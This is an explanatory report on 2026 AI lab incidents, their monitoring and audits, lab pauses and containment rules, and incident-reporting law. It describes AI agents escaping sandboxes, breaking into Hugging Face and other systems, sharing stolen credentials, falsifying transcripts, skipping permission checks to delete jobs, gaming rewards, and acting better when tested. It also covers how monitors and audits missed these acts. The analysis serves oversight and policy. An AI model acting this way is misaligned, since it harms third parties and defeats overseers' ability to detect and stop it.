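Such a sample could have missed the intrusions in Anthropic's tests. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Opus 4.7 took about 270 actions that were not aimed at its intended target. By a rough calculation, a monitor that independently sampled each of these at 0.2% would have had about a 42% chance ($1 - 0.998^{270}$) of seeing at least one. It would then have had to recognise the problem, and a single hacking command looks normal in a test where hacking is the assignment. Nobody noticed any of the intrusions until the July search, and Mowshowitz cites that failure as evidence against Anthropic's claim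 that it would notice a misaligned model.

In another incident in the August report, an agent avoided monitoring without trying to. An employee whose use of AI was not logged gave the agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start helpers that skipped the usual permission checks, and one helper deleted many computing jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the helpers from skipping the checks, though its monitoring still does not cover all employees and all use of those machines.

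### METR's reviews of the August report

METR reviewed the misalignment chapter on 20 October. Jurkovic and colleagues call the review "relatively lightweight". They had agreed to it before Anthropic announced broader access for independent evaluators, and they expect different terms in future. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) presented METR as questioning the report's methodology.

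Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether its conclusions followed from its evidence, but not whether the evidence was complete. That is a serious limitation for this rating, because the strongest reason for raising it was in transcripts that Anthropic itself had not examined. Anthropic published its analysis of those transcripts on 23 October, three days after the review.

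METR had much more access when it reviewed the chapter on automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which is automation doubling the pace of AI progress. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says this risk rating stayed at "low", but METR's review of the February report gives the earlier rating as "very low".

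Since April, Anthropic's policy has also let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, request an external review of a Risk Report. According to Mowshowitz, the trust had not requested one for the August report.

### One premise tested: audits would give a warning

Anthropic examines each model for signs of misalignment before release, and it cites the results as evidence in the August report. The report claims, for example, that unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely "given our alignment assessment". Four weeks later, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed the misalignment behind its cyber incidents.

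How much a clean audit should reassure anyone depends on how often the audit finds a problem that is there. Let $q$ be the probability of serious misalignment before the audit and $s$ the probability that the audit would detect it. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability that remains after a clean result is

$$\frac{q(1-s)}{q(1-s) + (1-q)}$$

If $q$ is 10%, an audit that finds 90% of problems would reduce it to about 1%, while one that finds half would reduce it only to about 5%. These numbers are invented, and one failure to give a warning does not show the real detection rate. But if Anthropic has overestimated that rate, it has underestimated the remaining risk.

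Anthropic can reasonably defend its claim about pervasive misalignment, because such misalignment would by definition appear in many situations and give an audit many chances to find it. Anthropic says the misalignment in the incidents was a more severe form of behaviour it already knew about, and that it appeared under an unusual combination of conditions the company had never tested. The failure to find it is therefore less relevant to pervasive misalignment than to two other claims in the August report, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that the expected harm from unknown, context-dependent misalignment is also low.

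Anthropic already had less confidence in the second of those claims than in the claim about pervasive misalignment, and Mowshowitz thought the argument for it amounted to little more than the company's past experience. The September findings make that experience less reassuring, because they show that serious misbehaviour can go unnoticed until someone happens to create the right conditions. The January intrusion by an early version of Opus 4.6 preceded all of Anthropic's 2026 ratings, but the company found it only in August.

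Two other problems could make audits less likely to detect even pervasive misalignment. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Anthropic thinks this only partly undermines its audits, while Mowshowitz expects the effect to be largest in dangerous models. Developers may also train a model, deliberately or not, to do well on the measures they plan to use. Claude raised a similar concern in a review of the risk assessment that Anthropic included in the report.

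Anthropic has since added a hacking exercise to its pre-release tests, which should help catch a repeat of the same failure, but the company expects that other gaps remain. A future rating could therefore give less weight to clean audits and more to containment and monitoring that work even when an audit has missed something.

### OpenAI's capability levels and the gpt-oss tests

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model is "High" in one of these if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High or Critical model, and also while it develops a Critical one.

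The two companies' systems therefore handle the same incident differently. Anthropic rates misalignment but not hacking, while OpenAI has levels for hacking skill but none for misalignment. An incident can raise an OpenAI level if it reveals new skill. Misbehaviour that takes little skill, such as logging in with a leaked password, would not raise the level, but it should affect OpenAI's judgement of whether its safeguards are adequate. Under OpenAI's framework, that judgement takes into account whether a model follows instructions and whether people can oversee it.

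OpenAI had deliberately tested gpt-oss without safeguards in 2025, before releasing it. Anyone can download and modify the weights of this family of models, so refusals offer little protection because users can train them away. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They removed the model's refusals, then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they used tasks related to creating a threat and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they used capture-the-flag tasks.

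Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that was below the High level in both fields. The modified model may have been slightly better at biology than other open models, but it was not far ahead of them. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. METR reviewed the method and published its recommendations, with OpenAI's response, in October 2025.

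In the gpt-oss tests, researchers estimated what a malicious person could do with the model, so they could assume that the user would supply the intent and ignore the model's own tendencies. That assumption works for misuse but does not cover the July break-in, in which OpenAI's agents chose a target that nobody had given them. The incident also involved an internal prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so an assessment made only before release would have come too late.

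The break-in still strengthens the case for a Critical hacking rating, but it does not settle it. The framework's description of Critical skill includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's agents exploited unknown flaws, but they also relied on leaked credentials and a very large number of attempts, and one successful campaign does not show that they could do the same to many well-defended systems.

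By mid-August OpenAI was slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities, according to Axios. A model from the Astra family had taken part in the July attack on OpenAI's own systems, but Axios does not connect the attack with the decision to slow the release.

OpenAI reports evidence about its models' behaviour in system cards. Its card for GPT-5.6, for example, describes misaligned actions that OpenAI found when simulating its internal use of the model. But such findings alone are not an argument about overall risk. According to Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, the earlier GPT-5.5 card has substantially more evidence about loss of control than xAI's card for Grok 4.1, but Meta did notably better by combining its evidence on Muse Spark into an overall assessment.

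Redwood Research also found that none of these three documents addressed whether misalignment could spread between copies of a model while in use. It said Anthropic's April report on Mythos Preview did discuss this danger, but thought the analysis looked added on to an argument built around other risks. OpenAI's message board, where agents passed each other stolen credentials and assignments, is an example of how such spread can begin.

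## Pauses, shelved models and new containment rules at the laboratories

OpenAI had already stopped part of its model training when Anthropic raised its risk rating in mid-August. Both companies announced more pauses and new rules over the following months. They linked many of these measures to the summer's incidents, but gave other reasons for two of the most conspicuous: a model that OpenAI shelved and a training run that Anthropic delayed.

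| Measure | When | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks | Announced 18 August | The Hugging Face break-in, and the hacking ability of its next model, Astra |
| OpenAI quarantines Internal Model 1 and sets out a four-part plan | Announced 26 August | Mainly the break-in |
| Anthropic pauses cyber tests and sets conditions for outside testers | Announced 31 August | Its own July disclosures and AISI's test |
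| OpenAI stops training and testing its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model had reached the internet |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September | Poor results in alignment tests |
| OpenAI ends live internet access in frontier training | Announced 23 October | The break-in and later incidents |
| Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model | Announced 30 November | Higher standards for security and alignment, with no incident involved |

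### OpenAI's first pauses and its four-part plan

Right after the break-in, OpenAI halted all runs of frontier models on its research machines that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also quarantined the weights of Internal Model 1, which had driven most of the attack. The quarantine is presumably why neither the outside investigators nor OpenAI's own researchers could rerun the model to find out why it behaved as it did.

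The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July that the break-in had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The August statement added a second reason, early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI did not say how long it would have paused for either reason alone. After the pause, it kept its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment.

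OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had covered many training runs but not the July tests. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. The monitoring is meant to catch unauthorised access, data theft, destructive actions and attempts to defeat safeguards. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity as it writes and pass possible problems to AI investigators, which examine the whole run. After the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it watches.

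OpenAI's technical report of 26 August divided the response into containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. The alignment work targets specific behaviours seen in July. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward an agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also building training tasks that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions, including those from other agents, and to keep to their original permissions when they find exposed credentials.

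Under the fourth heading, OpenAI promised clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. In July, the leaders who dealt with the compromised package server did not know about the message board that other staff had already seen, a problem that better sandboxes would not have solved.

### The September lapse and GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks after OpenAI published that plan, another of its models reached the internet during training. While working on a task that involved searching for information, the model sent questions to an outside chatbot through a misconfigured network service.

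日本時事新聞, a Japanese news site, gives the fullest account of the timing in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's own reports. Monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began checking it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. It then halted training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and added blocks at two independent layers.

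The lapse was much less serious than the July break-in, which OpenAI's monitoring did not detect. Staff also responded to it faster than they had responded to the attack on the company's own systems.

Still, the August plan fell short in two ways. OpenAI had said its new network controls would prevent a single compromise from opening a route to the internet, but in September one misconfiguration seems to have opened one. The response also took about two and a half hours, while the August rule calls for 30 minutes. That rule covers only the most serious alerts, and OpenAI may have put this one in a lower category, though unexpected internet access during training seems serious enough to qualify. OpenAI was still installing some of the new controls in late August, so the lapse may be due more to the plan being unfinished than to a flaw in it.

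During the September pause, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The Journal also reported that the model showed increased deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

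OpenAI attributed this decision to test results, but the July break-in may have contributed indirectly, because the company had tightened its alignment requirements in response. It is unclear whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have met the earlier standard. A company loses money and time when it shelves a model, so doing so is better evidence that the standard affects the company's decisions than a written rule would be. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

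### Offline training and a central stop

On 23 October OpenAI announced that it would train its frontier models without live internet access. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, linked the decision to "a series of incidents". OpenAI now uses a sandbox to limit what the model can do, a virtual machine to separate its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary to cut the whole group of machines off from the internet. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the system alerts security staff and stops the job automatically.

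In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a separate system that tracks all research use of the company's models and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The system acts on the infrastructure that produces the output, so it works even if a researcher has not written a stop function into a program. If the system fails, the models stop.

The 35 seconds are counted from when someone decides to stop a job. In September a person was looking at the problem within about 18 minutes, but the job ran for more than two hours after that. Control Room would have helped if staff had spent that time trying to shut the job down, but the automatic stop for internet access would have made more difference if they had spent it deciding what to do. The automatic stop would not cover an agent that does harm inside the network, as the agents did when they took over OpenAI's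 research cluster in July.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, fits these measures into three stages, with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next:

- In research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm.
- In internal deployment, staff use the model for real work, with access to the internet, company messages and source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before it, the model must pass tests that include whether it gets round security restrictions.
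- In external deployment, OpenAI adds further tests, including outside testing of its most capable models, and investigates suspicious use afterwards.

OpenAI says it may stop training or cancel a release if the evidence is insufficient. An internal safety group can review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI's disclosure policy lets any employee propose an incident for publication, and the safety group settles any disagreements. In one case OpenAI has published under this policy, a model in training got past the access controls on a government statistics site and took data.

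OpenAI also wants developers to make a written argument for safety before they continue a frontier training run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, the company wrote that every such run should require structured safety documentation. Ideally this would be a full safety case, a comprehensive argument backed by evidence, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. But OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. For now, the requirement is closer to a checklist with evidence attached than to a proof of safety.

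### Anthropic's measures of 31 August

Anthropic stopped its cyber tests in July and on 31 August explained what it had changed before restarting them. It had relied largely on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment, and concluded that it needed several. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still awaiting manual review at the end of August.

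In its own tests, Anthropic installed a classifier that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic adapted the version used in training to avoid giving models an incentive to evade the monitoring.

Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these conditions:

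- Tests run without internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before each one.
- Before a series of tests, the tester has the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirms that the task has a solution.
- The prompt states which targets and actions the model may use. It phrases limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims about the environment.
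- A monitor that knows the limits watches the run in real time. If the model exceeds them, it ends the exercise and alerts a person.

The conditions correspond closely to the problems in July, when Claude was told in prompts that it had no internet access and tasks sometimes became impossible partway through. Anthropic also follows them internally, and resumed outside tests once they were in place. At the end of August it was still preparing similar rules for partners that use Mythos 5 for defensive work without cyber safeguards.

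Many of the training and security changes described in the same post predate the incidents. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults and reinstated those only after repairing them. That month it also began a company-wide security drive and eventually moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

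Anthropic suspects that this work prevented worse incidents, but acknowledges gaps in it. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, and the company is tightening the rules for dismissing warnings. It had also overlooked tests in its security drive, especially those run by outside firms. Anthropic promised to say more about its defences in its next Risk Report.

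### Pressure from staff and Anthropic's delayed training run

A week after OpenAI admitted its role in the break-in, employees of several AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they asked for government help to build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary.

The letter had 1,134 signatories on 28 July, the day it was published, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI, according to a copy of the list made that day by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. The total had reached 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about it on 2 August. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed. Jain, who explained the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra two months later, also signed, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

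In endorsing the letter, Anthropic cited its own research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. It did not cite the break-in, although the letter's timing makes it look like a reaction to that event. Fortune (2026) later reported that growing concern was part of the reason both companies paused training. Neither company gave staff pressure as a reason for its pauses in its August statement.

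Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) reported that many people at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

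OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back. The July break-in supports Anthropic's point about internal models, since OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage. The employees' doubts are harder to assess without the test results behind them, although the employees had access to models that outsiders have not seen.

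Six days later Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company needed time to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. He added that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the delay.

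The essay also said that Anthropic had paused launches and was giving embedded evaluators access like that of employees, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed the essay but argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. His organisation, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That is a fair objection if the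 aim is to give society more time, but Amodei's stated aim was to prepare one company's next model, and six weeks could help with that even if the delay barely postpones dangerous capabilities.

Mowshowitz (2026) raises a more basic objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks Amodei's approach assumes that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, and he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". In early September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a more practical complaint in Fortune (2026). He called the temporary slowdowns a good first step, but wanted pacing that outsiders could predict and verify, along with preventive controls that "still seem to be missing". OpenAI's lapse less than three weeks later gave his complaint some support.

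### Evidence that the changes work

Some individual measures have experimental support. When AISI and Anthropic replayed their incidents, a plain prohibition stopped Mythos 5 in most runs, and Anthropic's internal research model reliably gave up if it was told early enough that it could quit. These results support clear limits and a safe way to stop, which both companies are now working on. However, the replays covered only known incidents, and reminders became less effective as an agent kept working.

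OpenAI had tried pausing and repairing a model in a similar way before the break-in became public. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes an internal model built to work for very long periods. During limited staff use, the model got past its sandbox to post results on a public website, despite instructions to post them only on the company's messaging service. OpenAI paused access, trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that examines whole sessions.

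When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It had seen no serious circumvention since restoring access several weeks earlier. This is encouraging for that model, but during some of those weeks OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face in tests where its monitors were not running. The wider coverage OpenAI now requires may therefore matter more than any improvement in the monitors.

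Deliberate attacks on the new defences are a harder test than replays. OpenAI has its strongest models work together to try to break out. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that they escaped hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks meant to be separate. OpenAI can now fix these flaws before another model uses them in training, but defences built after July still had serious flaws by the autumn.

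Anthropic reviewed recent tests run in its own sandboxes and found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden outside resources. Models had used several misconfigurations but had not compromised any outside system. The review provides little evidence about tests run by other firms, where all known intrusions by Anthropic's models occurred.

A period without incidents would also be weak evidence, because the worst behaviour is rare. Anthropic's first search found intrusions in six of 141,006 runs. If that rate stayed the same and the runs were independent, the chance of seeing no intrusion in the next 10,000 runs would be

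$$\left(1 - \frac{6}{141{,}006}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.65$$

So even if the changes had achieved nothing, Anthropic would have had about a 65% chance of seeing no failures in those runs. It would need about 70,000 runs to bring that chance down to 5%. The number needed is probably higher, because four of the six runs used the same scenario and so were not independent.

Outsiders have begun to check some of this work. METR and Redwood employees found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, which show that the system still needed work in the autumn but also give OpenAI specific problems to fix. On 2 November OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral, a security firm, would use its models to look for further weaknesses in its defences.

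## What regulators and legislators did with the disclosures

When OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents in July, it was unclear whether any law required them to. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed their own laws. Most of these rules apply only above some threshold of harm, and the EU law also exempts research and testing before a model's release.

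### What a developer has to report

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable ones, to report serious incidents. They must send relevant information to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, "without undue delay" (Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many terms in its definition of a serious incident vague or undefined.

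A Code of Practice fills in some of the detail. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Code is voluntary and that companies can show they comply with the Act in other ways. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, while Meta declined. The Code sets deadlines in days for reporting a serious incident, counted from when a company learns that its model was involved. It also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's own definition does not mention.

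California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Several of its provisions depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

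| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
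| California, SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control, or theft of or tampering with model weights, that causes death or injury; a model's deception of its developer that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Largely the same as in California | 72 hours |

New York's legislature had originally passed a broader bill. Under the June 2025 version, a model acting on its own initiative or a critical failure of technical controls could count as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. That definition would have fit the events of July 2026 quite well, but later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

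### The Hugging Face break-in

Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, concluded that the break-in would not have triggered a report under the laws of California, Illinois or New York. This is clearly right for most of California's definition, because the agents did not kill or injure anyone and no account suggests damage near $1 billion.

Deception of the developer is a less clear case. Bailey wrote in July, a month before outside investigators reported that some agents had falsified their transcripts. SB 53 excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, but ExploitGym tests hacking, so that exception may not apply. The deception would still have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and small-scale attempts to fool an automated scorer probably don't.

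The limited harm also makes it hard to meet the EU definition. Hugging Face lost control of production servers and credentials, but it recovered, and a platform for sharing models probably does not count as critical infrastructure. The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits much better. If OpenAI learned of its agents' role on 20 July, when the two companies exchanged information, it had until about 25 July to file a first report.

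Article 2(8) of the Act also exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank cep, Küsters points out that the test was internal and the main model unreleased. He therefore sees no clear channel for reporting such a case to the AI Office. He calls the gap structural because models undergo their most demanding tests before release.

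Two points strengthen the case for a duty to report. First, DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, noted that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, is a released product available in Europe. If it was already on the market when the attack began, the exemption is hard to apply to it, although it ran only about 5% of the agents involved. Second, the Act's preamble calls for a report when the "development or use" of a model causes a serious incident, though a preamble only guides how a law is read and cannot override its articles.

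Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, likewise conclude that the incident was reportable, but warn that future ones may not be. An attack carried out entirely by unreleased models would be harder to bring under the Act. In this case OpenAI notified the AI Office, so nobody had to decide whether the Act required a report. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, take the incident as evidence that US law needs better requirements for sharing information.

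### Mythos 5's malicious package

Anthropic's case falls further below the thresholds. As far as Anthropic knows, Claude Mythos 5's package reached only security vendors, and the break-in it caused at one of them is not a catastrophe under California's SB 53. The model also aimed its deception at the package's intended victims, while the law covers only deception of the developer. AISI's test would be excluded for the same reason, because Mythos 5 tried to deceive outside developers.

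In Europe, the case again depends mainly on the Code and on whether a break-in at one company counts as a "serious" breach. Anthropic identified its three July incidents on 24 July, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 29 July, the day before it published them. It is unclear whether Anthropic filed a formal report.

The research exemption applies differently to Mythos 5, because Anthropic supplies the model only to invited organisations. Supplying a model to even one business customer in the EU could count as placing it on the market. If so, the exemption would depend on whether Anthropic had such a customer when the test ran.

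Claude Opus 4.7's intrusion comes closer to the Act's own definition. The model downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted an account. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so the intrusion could qualify if European data protection law covered those users and Anthropic's conduct breached that law.

### What OpenAI told Brussels

In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to each other. European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed a report about this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, which cites Reuters. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, lists the wiki among the incidents that OpenAI did not report. Regnier would not say when the report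 arrived, which makes the two accounts hard to reconcile.

Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the wiki met the Act's definition of a serious incident. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and agents' messages on an abandoned site are far from serious harm to property. He thinks OpenAI had reasons to report it anyway. The company had just said it needed to disclose more, and under the Code, a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing".

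The other case involved RubyGems, an online registry of software for the Ruby programming language. Independent security researchers revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May, and said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. The Commission told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the matter.

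Euractiv inferred that OpenAI may read the duty to report rather narrowly, since it reported only its most serious known incident. That inference is much weaker if OpenAI did report the wiki incident, because the company would then have reported an event with little visible harm but not an alleged attack on a software registry. That choice fits no obvious reporting threshold.

The Code takes some account of smaller events. Hennis points out that it refers to "near misses" in three places, although the Act never uses the term. For instance, a signatory must reassess its whole safety framework if near misses suggest that its risks are no longer acceptable. It does not have to report each near miss, so regulators depend on the company to notice a pattern. The Code also suggests watching public forums for signs of how people use a model, which might have revealed the wiki.

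### The Commission's questions and planned investigations

On 31 July, Commission officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Two days later the Commission gained powers to enforce the rules. It can demand information, get access to models to evaluate them, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover and, in extreme cases, restrict a model's availability in Europe. Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, had listed these powers for members of the European Parliament, Agence Europe reported.

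Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The Commission can interview company staff during investigations, and it has launched a tool for whistleblowers. Tech Policy Press noted that the companies' duties had applied for a year by then. The rules were therefore binding during the July incidents, but the Commission could not yet punish anyone for breaking them.

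According to The EU AI Act Newsletter, the AI Office had relied until then on informal "technical compliance dialogues" and planned to use its formal powers only where these were not enough. It took its first formal step within a month. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the Commission sent information requests in late August to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

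By mid-October the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported. According to Constantin's summary in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

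Virkkunen had also consulted the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise on the Act. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a second-hand account of the Euronews report, the experts thought that leading laboratories had inadequate security and safety practices and that many incidents might be going unreported. They also warned that more capable models tend to drift further from their design objectives.

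On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. It has not found that either company broke the law.

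Lawyers dispute whether the Commission can pursue the cases. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. An unnamed Commission official accepted that the Commission would not police the testing phase, but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

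The comparison is a good argument for regulating containment, but it does not resolve the difficulty in the Act's text. The exemption depends on whether the testing came before a model's release, not on where the damage occurred. Article 2(8) excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so an accidental escape does not clearly fit. AISI's test, with its deliberately open internet connection, fits somewhat better, but AISI is a British government body and did not provide the models.

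By December, Bloomberg's sources were describing another approach, which could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This may be easier to defend when a company already sells powerful models in Europe, because it has a continuing duty to assess and reduce systemic risk. The Commission would still have to show that the duty covers an unreleased model such as OpenAI's Internal Model 1. If the duty doesn't, the Commission could focus on GPT-5.6 Sol and other released models, but that would leave out Internal Model 1, which did most of the damage.

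### Congress, the Federal Trade Commission and a lawsuit

American authorities had less AI-specific law to work with. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint it had made to law enforcement before OpenAI came forward. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. ARI's July letter had asked for an investigation to inform federal action.

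Chris Painter, METR's president, submitted written testimony to the Senate on 30 September about the Hugging Face break-in, patterns in agent risks across the industry, and ways to anticipate future incidents. METR had investigated the break-in from inside OpenAI, but only within the limits OpenAI set. Congress can compel companies to hand over documents and testify, so it could investigate matters that METR had no right to examine, such as why OpenAI's staff let a run continue after the 27 June alert.

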